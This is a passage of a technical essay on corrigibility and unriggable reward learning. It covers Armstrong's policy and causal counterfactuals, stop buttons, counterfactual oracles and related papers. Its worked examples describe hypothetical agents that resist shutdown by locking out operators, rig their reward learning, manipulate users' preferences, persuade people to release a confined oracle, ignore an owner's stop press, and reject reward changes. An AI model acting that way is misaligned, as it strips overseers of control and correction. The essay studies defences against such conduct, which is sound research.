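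The proof works only if the beliefs in I_Y are the agent's own. Armstrong therefore insists that designers compute the weight with the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong. A separate program might instead calculate the weight and treat drawn blinds in the operator's office as a sign of worry. An agent that knew the blinds had no effect on the operator's mood could then draw them to raise the weight whenever R_1 was the easier goal. In the agent's own model, the weight would no longer stay the same on average.

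### The same repair for any learning process

Armstrong and colleagues extend the construction from a single event to any learning process ρ. The environment μ now does the work of the starting state. For each environment, the new rule η gives a reward function the probability that the old process would have given it, on average, under the default policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π_0, μ) · P(R | h_n, ρ)

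The agent then combines η with its beliefs about the environment. The resulting process is uninfluenceable by definition, because η assigns reward functions to environments without depending on the agent's real policy.

For the child who asks a parent for career advice, the difficult world was BD, in which the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". A default policy determines which career the child is rewarded for in BD. This is banker if the default is to ask the mother and doctor if it is to ask the father. If the default is to toss a coin, the reward is an even mixture of R_1 and R_0. The child may still talk to either parent, but when the default is to ask the mother, the father's answer matters only as a clue to what she would say. Reading the father's diary can no longer help the child pick the more generous parent.

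The construction also stops the chess agent from swapping its reward functions so that it can score by losing. Suppose the default policy leaves the reward functions alone. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, whether or not it has swapped anything. With the earlier invented figures, its best expected score is 0.6, from trying to win, and it can no longer get 0.99 by losing on purpose.

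Another repair, which is purely algebraic, starts from the reward function that the agent would expect to end up with under the default policy. After each action, it adds a correction so that the average reward function over the possible observations equals the one from before the action. For example, an agent might have a default action that leads to R_1 whatever it observes, and a second action that leads to R_1 if a fair coin lands heads and to R_0 if it lands tails. The expected reward function at the start is R_1. The second action would change this to (R_1 + R_0)/2, so the repair adds the difference, (R_1 − R_0)/2, to both of its outcomes. Heads then leads to 3/2 R_1 − 1/2 R_0, and tails leads to 1/2 R_1 + 1/2 R_0.

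These average to R_1, so the process is unriggable, and the coin still affects the goal. But after heads the agent gains reward by doing badly at R_0, although no outcome of the original process rewarded that. The counterfactual construction cannot produce such negative weights because it only averages probabilities. In this example it gives R_1 whatever the agent does, so the coin no longer affects the goal.

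### The concert robot with a different bar reward

In the concert example, the wristbands the robot gave out determined its reward at the bar. Armstrong fixes this with a default policy of asking every attendee for ID. X is still the event that the attendee has a wristband. Under the default policy, every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so I_X(π_0, s) is 1 for an adult and 0 for a minor. I_Y is therefore the robot's current probability that the attendee is an adult.

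The robot now earns I_Y − (1 − I_Y), or 2I_Y − 1, for serving a drink, so it gains by serving exactly those attendees who are more likely than not to be adults. The entrance rewards stay the same.

An attendee who looks adult is an adult with probability 2/3. If the robot gives a wristband, there is a 1/300 chance that the person is a minor whom the staff then check, in which case the robot loses 1 and serves no drink. With probability 299/300, the staff make no correction, and the probability that the person is an adult rises slightly, to 200/299. Serving a drink is then worth 2 × 200/299 − 1, or about 0.338. Over both stages, giving the wristband is worth exactly 1/3.

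If the attendee looks under age, the probability that they are an adult is 1/3, and it stays close to that unless the robot asks for ID or the staff step in. Serving a drink would lose reward on average, so the robot would gain nothing from a wristband at the bar and could only be fined for it.

| Action at the entrance | Attendee looks under age | Attendee looks adult |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | −0.007 | 0.333 |
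| Withhold it | 0 | 0.327 |
| Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.333 |

*Average reward over both stages if the robot then serves those who are more likely than not to be adults. Own arithmetic from the model's probabilities.*

The robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and withholds them from the rest, as the designer intended. Giving a wristband to a young-looking attendee and then serving them a drink used to earn 0.987, but now loses 1/3 on average. About 33 percent of minors still get a drink, because they look adult and the robot has no easy way to find out more. The new reward removes the motive to give wristbands to young-looking attendees, but it does not help the robot judge age.

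The robot also has a new reason to learn attendees' ages. If the penalty for asking for ID were less than 1/3, it would ask everybody, because knowing an attendee's age would raise its reward at the bar by more than the penalty. The original robot would not ask even if there were no penalty. For a young-looking attendee, checking ID without a penalty would bring it 1/3 on average, compared with 0.987 for simply giving the wristband.

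### What the default policy has to provide

The concert robot works because its default policy sorts adults from minors. If the default were to withhold every wristband, adults would get wristbands only from the staff, in 1 percent of cases, so the weight could never exceed 0.01. Serving a drink would reduce the robot's reward by at least 0.98, and it would serve nobody. If the default were to give everyone a wristband, the weight would be 1 for adults and 0.99 for minors, and the robot would serve everybody, including minors whom the staff had just caught. Both results assume that the starting state records only the attendee's age and leaves the staff's checks to chance. The weight is unriggable under all three defaults, so the designer cannot use Theorem 7 to choose among them.

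Armstrong names two standard choices. The first is an agent that always picks an action with no effect. If X is a person's choice of reward function, the real agent then pursues the goal the person would have chosen if it had been inactive. The second is an agent that only follows a script designed to learn about X, such as asking every attendee for ID.

If the counterfactual is that the agent does nothing, the agent cannot manipulate anyone in it. But the designer needs to know that the agent has a null action, and that people would still make a meaningful choice without the agent's involvement. It is not obvious what the null action is for a warehouse robot in the middle of lifting a crate. People also press stop buttons in response to what a machine does, so if the robot had stood still all day, the operator might have had no reason to press the button, even when the robot's actual behaviour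 is a good reason to press it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study doing nothing as a default for systems that can change their users' preferences. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the system gets a reward of −100 for the first step. Once he is converted, it gets 100 for each further step in which it shows him conspiracy content. A system that scores every step by Bob's preferences at that moment therefore converts him whenever it has more than two steps.

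The natural shifts reward instead scores each step by the preferences Bob would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. It weights each possible set of preferences by its probability under inaction, much as the policy counterfactual does. If Bob starts with his ordinary preferences, inaction leaves them unchanged, so converting him only reduces the system's reward.

But Carroll and colleagues show that the same reward can still lead to harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to hate it. Had the assistant done nothing, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the natural shifts reward favours turning him into a poet and keeping him one, however unhappy he becomes. The assistant gains nothing from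 changing his preferences as such, but changes them as a side effect of pursuing the goal he would have had under the default policy.

Their other objection is that this default excludes improvements in what people want. People sometimes use an AI system because they want it to change them, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A reward based on what they would have wanted without the system ignores whatever they have learned from it.

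A pure learning policy can do better here because it can ask questions and explain things before it takes the answer, but the designer has to know more about it. If the policy asks leading questions, the person's answers still become the goal, and the agent will pursue it faithfully. The policy must also specify exactly what counts as asking and whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues note that even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", and that designers have to work out much of this rigorously in advance.

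The agent does not have to carry out the script, so the script can be slow or expensive. The concert robot, for example, never asks for ID because asking costs too much. The script only has to be a safe source of answers.

For either default, the agent must be able to predict events that do not occur. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers when this is possible. In its example, an agent moves around a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function to favour diamonds. Other squares let the agent change the reward function itself. An ordinary agent uses them so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

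Everitt and colleagues then choose a default policy of walking to the user and staying there. The agent works out that the user would have corrected its reward function under this policy, so it gathers diamonds. They assume that the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user makes corrections. More generally, the agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual if the process that produces the reward function is stable, learnable and the same in the real and counterfactual situations. The rocks and diamonds example easily meets this condition, but it is much harder to be sure that a person who has worked with an agent for a year would answer by the same process as one who has never met it.

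Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in this approach over methods that infer people's true goals directly from their behaviour. Those methods need an assumption about how behaviour reflects goals, and the agent cannot check this assumption against data because nobody observes the true goal. But the agent can observe the correction a user makes in a given situation and learn to predict it. They add that both approaches can require a lot of computation.

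Everitt and colleagues also say that, under some assumptions, for instance that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, a counterfactual agent's only reason to influence the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Usually this is welcome, as with the robot that would ask for ID if asking carried a smaller penalty. But they warn that an agent might forcibly interrogate its user to learn what the user wants. The policy counterfactual removes the reward for changing the answer, but the agent still gains from knowing it. If a designer objects to some ways of obtaining information, R_1 and R_0 have to penalise them.

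### A test in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested their version of the construction with a simulated child in a grid four squares wide and three high. The father stands one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money directly north of the start is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, R_1, and a stethoscope directly south is worth 1 under the doctor's, R_0. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. An episode ends when the child reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

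The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts. If it asks neither parent, its reward function is an even mixture of R_1 and R_0. The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses the repaired process, with a default policy of moving east three times. That policy leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the agent's correct reward function is whichever one the mother would name.

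Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. There were 36 situations, because each of the twelve squares could be combined with certainty about R_1, certainty about R_0, or an even split. The agents tried a random action 10 percent of the time. The researchers ran the learning 1,000 times for each setting, averaged the results, and repeated this for four priors over the parents' answers.

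| Prior | Standard agent, by its own process | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother certain to say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both certain to say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, at even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

*Expected reward of the best policy that each agent learned.*

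In the first setting, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money because it already knows what the mother would say. The standard agent knows this too, but its reward function becomes R_1 only if it visits her. It takes five moves to reach her and return to the money, and so loses 0.4 in reward. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so this is a case of the certain sacrifice of reward that riggable processes can produce.

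In the second setting, both parents would say "doctor", and the standard agent makes the opposite mistake by avoiding them. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so it calculates that going north earns 4.9, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn only 0.7. Judged by what either parent would have said, the money is the wrong object and the agent earns −0.1. The counterfactual agent goes south and earns 0.9.

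When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother, so it earns 5.0 instead of 5.2. The parents disagree half the time, and the standard agent then fetches the wrong object, which lowers its average to 2.45 by the mother's standard. If the parents are known to agree, both agents ask the father. His answer reveals what the mother would say, so the counterfactual agent doesn't need to follow its default policy.

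The third column shows what Armstrong and colleagues call the standard agent's true reward, meaning its reward as judged by the counterfactual process. The comparison therefore assumes that the mother is right. If the default policy were to visit the father instead, the standard agent in the third setting would score 5.2, because it asks the father and his answer would determine the true reward. The counterfactual agent would do the same. In the first setting, under the same default, the counterfactual agent would fetch the stethoscope for 0.9, while the standard agent's trip to the mother and the money would be worth −0.5. Only the second setting favors the counterfactual agent regardless of which parent is right, because both agree that the child should be a doctor and the standard agent still goes for the money.

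The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the method, which is learning from experience what someone would have said in circumstances that did not arise. Each environment fixes both parents' answers, and the researchers tell the agent how likely each environment is. All the values in the table follow from the rules of the grid by simple arithmetic, and an agent trained with Q-learning does find these policies. The results illustrate the faults of riggable learning well, but they are weak evidence that a large system could compute its counterfactual reward accurately.

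Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to develop practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) later tested a related behaviour, whether agents in a simulated fruit-gathering task accept changes to their reward function. The child in the grid never faces this choice. In one version of the task, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent rejected about 95 percent of the changes and accepted 5 percent. An agent trained with the paper's method, the corrigibility transformation, rejected none and accepted 98 percent.

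*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies counterfactual forecasts to training, using them to decide which individual updates the agent should learn from. It reports optimal results in settings where methods that keep an agent close to a trusted policy often failed either to prevent reward hacking or to learn the task. The method needs no safe reference policy, whereas the quality of a policy counterfactual depends on the default the designer chooses.

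## Which branch does such an agent optimise, and does the real event still steer it?

A compound reward with an unriggable weight gives the agent no motive to change the weight. The agent must still act while it is unsure which reward function applies, and it does so by averaging over the branches, the possible courses of events. If the weight on R_1 is w, an action that scores r_1 under R_1 and r_0 under R_0 is worth

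w · r_1 + (1 − w) · r_0

Suppose one action earns 10 under R_1 and nothing under R_0, and another earns 1 under R_0 and nothing under R_1. The banker's and doctor's rewards had these scales in the example of the child and its parents. The actions are worth 10w and 1 − w, so the agent pursues R_1 whenever w exceeds 1/11, even when it is 90 percent sure that R_0 is the right goal.

If the agent can also choose a compromise that earns 6 under R_1 and 0.7 under R_0, it does so when w lies between about 0.05 and 0.15, even though the compromise isn't the best action under either reward function. Such an agent optimises the mixture, in which a branch with higher stakes counts for more, rather than picking the most likely branch and optimising for that.

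### How strong a person's signal has to be

To steer this agent, a person has to move w past the threshold of 1/11, where the odds of R_1 against R_0 are 1 to 10. An agent that starts at even odds will therefore switch to R_0 only after evidence that is more than ten times as likely if R_0 is right as if R_1 is right. If the best action under R_1 earned 1,000 instead of 10, the evidence would have to be more than a thousand times as likely.

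This can leave a person with no influence. In the earlier example of the worried or content operator, pressing the stop button raised the policy counterfactual's weight to 0.82, and not pressing it lowered the weight to 0.18. Shutting down earned 10 under R_1 and continuing to work earned 12 under R_0, so the agent shut down only if the weight was above 12/22, or about 0.55, and it therefore did as the operator indicated. If continuing to work earned only 1, that threshold would fall to 1/11. The agent would then shut down whether or not the operator pressed the button, because even 0.18 is above 1/11. It would have no reason to lock the door, but the operator could no longer keep it running.

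A designer can divide R_1 by 10 to bring the threshold back to 1/2. But choosing the divisor requires knowing how much each goal can yield, and that changes whenever the agent finds a better way to pursue one of them. Adding a constant to R_1 doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, which depends only on differences in score within each branch. The expected weight on R_1 is the same under every policy, so the constant changes every policy's score by the same amount.

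### Acting as if an event were impossible

If every outcome in a branch has the same score, the agent has nothing to gain or lose there, and the branch drops out of its planning. Armstrong calls this effective disbelief. Let Z be an unriggable event, R the agent's ordinary reward function and c any constant. The new reward is

R′ = I_Z · c + (1 − I_Z) · R

The value of a policy is then P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · V, where V is the average of R over the branches in which Z does not happen. No policy changes P(Z), so the agent ranks its policies by V alone. An agent that was certain Z would never happen would rank them the same way.

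Armstrong explains this with a bet on a coin. If the agent's losses do not count when the coin lands heads, it will bet any amount on tails at any odds, as someone who thought heads impossible would, though its own beliefs about the coin remain accurate throughout. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten has seen the coin and is about to report. The agent prepares mainly to hear "tails", since the witness says this in nine-tenths of the branches that count. If the witness says "heads", the agent keeps its money on tails, as if the witness had made a mistake.

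Z has to be unriggable. Otherwise, the agent gains by causing Z when c is high and preventing it when c is low.

In Armstrong's application to the concert robot, Z is the event that the staff do not check an attendee, which has a probability of 99 percent. The robot then behaves as if the staff checked everyone. If it gives a wristband to someone who looks under age, it loses 1 if the person is a minor, which is true in two cases out of three, and earns 1 at the bar otherwise. This averages −1/3, while withholding the wristband averages 0, so the robot withholds it. For someone who looks adult, giving the wristband is worth 1/3. The robot now follows the designer's intended policy.

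The robot treats the other 99 percent of attendees properly only because it cannot tell in advance whom the staff will check. If it could, for instance because the inspector always started at the same table, every action towards an unchecked attendee would earn the same reward, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the right one. Unriggability doesn't prevent this, since an agent that cannot change Z may still learn it early.

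### An oracle that earns reward only for unread answers

The best-known use of effective disbelief concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle from confinement, and that escaping would bring it the highest possible reward.

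Their counterfactual oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, a chance event E, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the true value of F and scores the answer, for example by −(F − o)². If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

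R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is the score. This is effective disbelief with c = 0, where Z is the event that people read the answer. The best answer is the average value of F given E. A message that tricks its reader into releasing the oracle gains it nothing, because reading happens only after the episode has ended. Armstrong and colleagues count the design as a version of their counterfactual construction.

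Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, a company earns 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a public forecast, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

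The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. Under the experiment's rules, even a perfect counterfactual oracle misses the public outcome by 30 percent of the company's undisturbed profit, a mean squared error of about 19. If the undisturbed profit is 6, an oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could avoid this error by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. That forecast would be right only because people had read it, and the counterfactual oracle gets no reward for such self-fulfilling forecasts.

 

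The answer describes the branch in which nobody read it, and whether that is useful depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-negating prophecies, warnings that stop being true because someone acts on them. A town council, for example, needs a forecast of the flood damage that would occur if the town never saw the forecast. The unread branch is less helpful for a question such as whether a medical treatment will work. As Armstrong and O'Rourke note, the answer is informative only if somebody actually tests the treatment after the answer is erased unread. Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded for answers that people do read, and its safety depends on a short list of harmless answers.

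The objection most relevant to everyday use is that an erasure rarely hides an answer completely. Users who lose an answer will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users to rephrase the question anyway. They also describe two companies that each consult their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes its own answer stays hidden while the other's becomes public.

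In the profit experiment, if the market reacts to either oracle's forecast in the same way and one oracle publishes 6, the other should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and the predictions keep rising until both settle on 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the design was meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the imagined world would have to be one in which no oracle can exist. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to make predictions about such a world, which may also be too unlike the real one for those predictions to be useful.

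In the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one critic asks how anyone could secure the automated scorer against a far more intelligent system, particularly when nobody is allowed to read the answers it scores. A defender replies that the scorer can be very simple, since it only has to measure the distance between two numbers. This simplicity protects the calculation, but the scorer also needs a source for the true value of F, and the oracle might find a way to influence that source.

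The oracle must also care only about the current question. A commenter under *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the design, imagines an oracle that gives every question the same manipulative answer until someone reads it. The reply is that the reward is episodic, so the oracle gains nothing from what happens after the episode. Another commenter doubts that this is enough, because an oracle might treat its answer as evidence that similar oracles gave the same answer in the past.

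Finally, learning is slow. If erasures happen 1 percent of the time, the oracle learns from one answer in a hundred. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines erasures to the oracle's planning model, so users never lose an answer. The oracle then depends on that model to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer.

### When the real event still counts

The policy counterfactual weights R_1 by the probability that X would have happened under the default policy. An actual button press affects this weight only as evidence, by changing the agent's estimate of what the operator would have done under the default policy. Armstrong therefore calls the method "not useful" for people who want X to give them control over the agent in the actual world.

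The real event and its counterfactual can still coincide. People may settle X before the agent starts, as with the note put in an envelope an hour ago. No policy could then have changed X, so learning what happened is the same as learning what would have happened. X may also come later but not depend on anything the agent does, as when an owner in another city reads a bank statement and decides whether to stop a project. Or the agent may follow the default policy until the decision, so the real and counterfactual courses of events are the same up to that point.

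Even in these cases, a real press raises the weight to 1 only if the starting state in the agent's model includes whatever determines the decision. If the weight stays below 1 and the rewards are unequal, the agent may disregard the press.

None of these cases covers a person who reacts to what the agent has done. A garden robot, for example, has a default policy of standing still, and X is the event that its owner presses the stop button. R_1 gives 10 for shutting down and R_0 gives 12 for carrying on. There is a 30 percent chance that the owner is attached to an old pear tree. If the robot stands still, she presses the button with probability 0.02, whether or not she is attached to the tree. The robot starts to fell the tree, and she now presses with probability 0.95 if she is attached to it and 0.05 if she is not.

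She runs out and presses the button. The robot correctly infers with probability 0.89 that she is attached to the tree. But if it had stood still, the tree would have been safe and she would have had no reason to press the button. The weight on R_1 therefore stays at 0.02. Shutting down is worth 0.2 and carrying on is worth 11.76, so the robot fells the tree.

The same rule applies when the agent wins someone over. A manager who would have stopped a project if the agent had done nothing might let it continue after seeing good results. The agent would still shut down if it could work out what she would have decided otherwise. The policy counterfactual disregards every change of mind that the agent causes, whether by deception, by a threat or by showing a person something true. It therefore doesn't require a theory of manipulation, but it also excludes corrections that people make because they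 have seen the agent at work.

A better default policy can recover some of them. If the default were to show the owner the plan for the garden and wait, an owner attached to the tree would press with, say, probability 0.95, and any other owner with probability 0.05. After the real press, the weight would be about 0.85 and the robot would stop. But the designer would have to make sure that the script showed the tree on the plan, because a default policy can account only for objections to things it presents to the owner.

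### An update that would not have happened

The counterfactual reward-function agent of Everitt and colleagues has the same weakness. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, it gathers diamonds because its default policy, which they call a safe policy, leads to the user who corrects its reward function. If the designer instead chose standing still as the safe policy, the agent would not meet the user under that policy, and the reward function it optimises would still favour rocks. The real agent would then keep gathering rocks even if it happened to pass the user and received the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore an actual update that would not have occurred under the safe policy.

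They contrast this design with direct learning, in which the agent has no reward function for anyone to update, at least in principle. The agent tries to serve the user's intended goal and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, a direct learning agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy, and disregards sources it knows to be untrustworthy. It needs no default policy. In the garden, it could take the owner's press as evidence that she wants the tree to stay, even though its own conduct provoked the press.

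A direct learning agent can ignore updates too, if it judges them uninformative. This is harmless when the update is a mistake. But the agent's judgement depends on the designer's assumptions about how people's corrections relate to their intentions, and if those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should have followed. For a stop button, the counterfactual agent's blind spot looks more serious, because people press such buttons mainly in response to what a machine is doing. Direct learning is the riskier choice where the agent can easily corrupt the feedback and the designer cannot say what corrupted feedback would look like.

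Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to keep some real control over either design. The agent plans with its current learning process and ignores the possibility that the user might later replace that process, so it has no reason to prevent a replacement. If the counterfactual calculation causes trouble, the user can install a process that always returns the agent's present reward function, and updates to that function take effect again. The user's real decision then counts, but because the agent does not plan for it, the agent also has no reason to keep the means of replacement working.

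### Immunity to rigging and correction at run time

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. To see why for a single event, suppose that the real X has full control, so that in every complete history the weight on R_1 is I_X and the rest is on R_0. The expected weight on R_1 under a policy π is then P(X | π), which is the same for every policy only if the agent cannot affect the probability of X. If the agent can affect it, as it can for almost any decision by people who are watching the agent, the process is riggable.

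A designer who insists on an unriggable process therefore has to decide in advance how the agent will interpret people's later behaviour. Mistakes in that decision are hard to repair, because a later instruction to change it has no special standing in the process. If people can change the goal as they go, the designer can repair mistakes, but the agent has a motive to influence the changes.

Armstrong and colleagues raise the possibility of compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. One simple candidate is to give the real event a share ε of the weight and leave the rest to its counterfactual:

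w = ε · I_X + (1 − ε) · I_Y

If the agent changes the probability of X by δ, the expected weight changes by εδ, so a small ε leaves little motive to interfere. But a real press can also move the weight by at most ε. For the owner in the garden to stop the robot, the weight has to rise from 0.02 to more than 6/11, which requires ε to be at least 0.54. The robot then has more than half of its original motive to keep her away from the button. With this mixture, reducing the motive to interfere reduces the owner's control by the same factor.

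The conflict arises because the weights on R_1 and R_0 add up to 1 in every history. Armstrong's causal counterfactual drops this condition and ties the reward to rare events that the agent cannot affect.

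## How can an event that the agent could rig still decide what it does?

The causal counterfactual uses two rare events, which Armstrong calls Y1 and Y0. Y1 can happen only together with X, and Y0 only together with not-X, so the real X determines which of the two could have happened. The reward is

R = I_Y1 R_1 + I_Y0 R_0

Most of the time neither Y1 nor Y0 happens, and the agent's actions then earn no reward. But the agent cannot tell whether one of them has happened, so it should choose the policy that does best in the cases where one has.

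### A button that chance can press or block

Suppose an operator can press a stop button at one fixed moment, and X is the event that the button goes down. A hidden device reads the result of a random process. With probability 0.001 it presses the button itself (Y1), and with probability 0.001 it jams the button so that it stays up (Y0). Otherwise the device does nothing and the operator decides whether to press the button. The agent can observe the button but not the device.

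If the button goes down, the device cannot have jammed it, so Y0 did not happen. Y1 may have happened, although the operator's hand is a far more likely cause. R_0 now has a weight of zero and R_1 has a small positive weight, so the agent does whatever is best under R_1. If the button stays up, only Y0 is still possible, and the agent does whatever is best under R_0. (Version 3 of Armstrong's paper swaps the labels here and rules out Y1 after a successful press. Its conclusion, that the agent then maximises R_1, follows from the definition only with the labels as given above.)

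With the device installed, the earlier example of the operator and the door (10 for shutting down under R_1, 12 for continuing to work under R_0) looks like this:

| | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the button goes down | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Weight on R_1 if it goes down | 0.002 | 1 |
| Probability that the button stays up | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Weight on R_0 if it stays up | 0.002 | 0.001 |
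| Expected reward | 0.022 | 0.022 |

*Invented figures, rounded.*

The weight on R_1 after a press is the probability that the device pressed the button, 0.001, divided by the probability that the button goes down at all. Locking the door makes a press 500 times rarer, but it also makes the weight on R_1 after a press 500 times larger. The agent therefore gains nothing from the lock. If locking the door would lose it any reward, it leaves the door open, and the operator's decision determines what it does.

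The losing goal has a weight of exactly zero, unlike under the policy counterfactual, so the size of its reward no longer matters. The agent also has no use for the operator's private notes, because the operator's mood doesn't affect the device. But it does have a reason to watch the button. If it covered its camera, it would have to choose without seeing the button and could get a reward of at most 0.012.

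The garden robot felling a pear tree would stop when its owner pressed the button, but it would not have spared the tree to avoid upsetting her. In the branches where Y1 or Y0 happens, the device controls the button regardless of her opinion of the felling.

### From a detonator to a three-sided die

Armstrong had used chance events this way for years. His technical report *Utility indifference* (2010), which shares its title with the Arbital entry, begins with a guard who can blow up an AI if it misbehaves. This gives the AI a reason to seize the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's goal so that it is indifferent to the result of a quantum measurement, then wiring the explosives so that one result almost certainly sets them off. He prefers a quantum measurement to an event the AI is merely ignorant about because the probability stays constant and the AI cannot discover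 beforehand that one result is impossible. Such a discovery would make its formula divide zero by zero.

*Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) uses a chance event to make a counterfactual easier to define. To compare a change of goal with what would have happened without it, Armstrong imagines a process that leaves the goal alone with probability 1 in 10^100 and changes it otherwise. The counterfactual can then be expressed as an ordinary conditional probability, although in practice the goal always changes.

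Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, generalizes this approach. The designer picks a random event that the AI cannot manipulate and makes the important outcome depend on it. The event could come from a chaotic process or a past process whose result is recorded but not yet revealed. In the comments, Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, took the proposal to be about how an agent should imagine its own alternative actions. He objected that it would just reproduce causal decision theory, a standard theory of rational choice. Armstrong replied that he meant events outside the agent's decision, and that he wanted to replace the button press with something harder to hack.

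In these early designs, chance could only stop a change of goal from going through. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) adds a chance of the opposite kind. A three-sided die blocks the button with a small probability ε, presses it with probability ε and leaves it alone the rest of the time. Apart from a constant factor, the resulting reward is

q · (average of R_0 if something forces the button to stay up) + (1 − q) · (average of R_1 if something forces it down)

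where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. "Causal" refers to this forcing. An outside intervention sets the button, whatever anyone had intended. The post also finds two dangers in an agent that disregards the branches where the die does nothing.

Having a random device press the button matters because an agent that only compared histories with and without a press could still manipulate the comparison. *All the indifference designs* (2017) describes this fault in methods that assign a press a fixed probability, however often presses really happen. The agent can make real presses rarer while making them coincide with higher rewards, and the calculation doesn't count the drop in frequency. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 20 on quiet days and 0 on busy days, and the two are equally common. By keeping the operator away on busy days, the agent would raise its average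 reward after a press from 10 to 20. A random device presses the button as often on busy days as on quiet ones, so keeping the operator away doesn't change the average over the device's presses.

### What the two events must satisfy

Definition 10 in version 4 of Armstrong's paper makes the design general. Write I_Y1(h) for the probability of Y1 in the light of a history h, and min_π for the lowest value that any policy π of the agent could produce. The reward has the form given at the start, and four conditions apply at every history h:

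- Y1 and Y0 are unriggable, so I_Y1(h) and I_Y0(h) do not depend on what the agent does next.
- Y1 is never more probable than X would be if the agent did its utmost to prevent X. Likewise, Y0 is never more probable than not-X would be if the agent did its utmost to bring about X. In symbols, I_Y1(h) ≤ min_π P(X | h, π) and I_Y0(h) ≤ min_π P(not-X | h, π).
- I_Y1 is independent of R_1, and I_Y0 is independent of R_0.
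- At least one of the two events is still possible: I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) > 0.

In the button example, the second condition holds with equality. Even behind a locked door, the button is pressed with probability 0.001, because the device may press it, and this is exactly the probability of Y1. If the agent could also disconnect the device, it could reduce the probability of a press to zero, and the condition would then require the weight on R_1 to be zero too.

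Together, the second and fourth conditions limit the agent's power over X. If the agent could guarantee X, I_Y0(h) would have to be zero. If it could guarantee not-X, I_Y1(h) would have to be zero. If it could guarantee whichever outcome it chose, both weights would have to be zero, which would break the fourth condition. So the agent may have almost complete control over the button, but there must always be at least one outcome it cannot guarantee.

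Version 3 has no independence condition, and instead of a positive sum it requires a constant one:

I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) = c

This looks like a technical detail, but it defeats the purpose of the design. Suppose that every complete history shows whether X happened. If it did, the second condition makes I_Y0 zero, so I_Y1 must equal c. If it did not, I_Y1 is zero. Thus I_Y1 is always c times I_X, and averaging over histories gives

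P(Y1 | π) = c · P(X | π)

Y1 is unriggable, so the left side is the same for every policy. If c is above zero, X must then be unriggable too, and the designer could have used a plain compound reward instead. The button is a numerical example. Before the decisive moment, the two weights add up to 0.002. After a press, their sum is 0.001 divided by the probability of a press, which equals 0.002 only if that probability is one half. If the agent could change that probability, the device would fail version 3's condition.

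Version 4 lets the sum vary, so the weight after a press can rise when the agent makes presses rarer. Letting the sum vary also has a side effect, which the added independence condition addresses.

### Why the settled event decides the goal

X is settled at a history h if it is certain to happen whichever policy the agent follows from there, so that min_π P(X | h, π) = 1. By Theorem 11, the agent follows a policy that maximises R_1 if X is settled, and one that maximises R_0 if not-X is settled.

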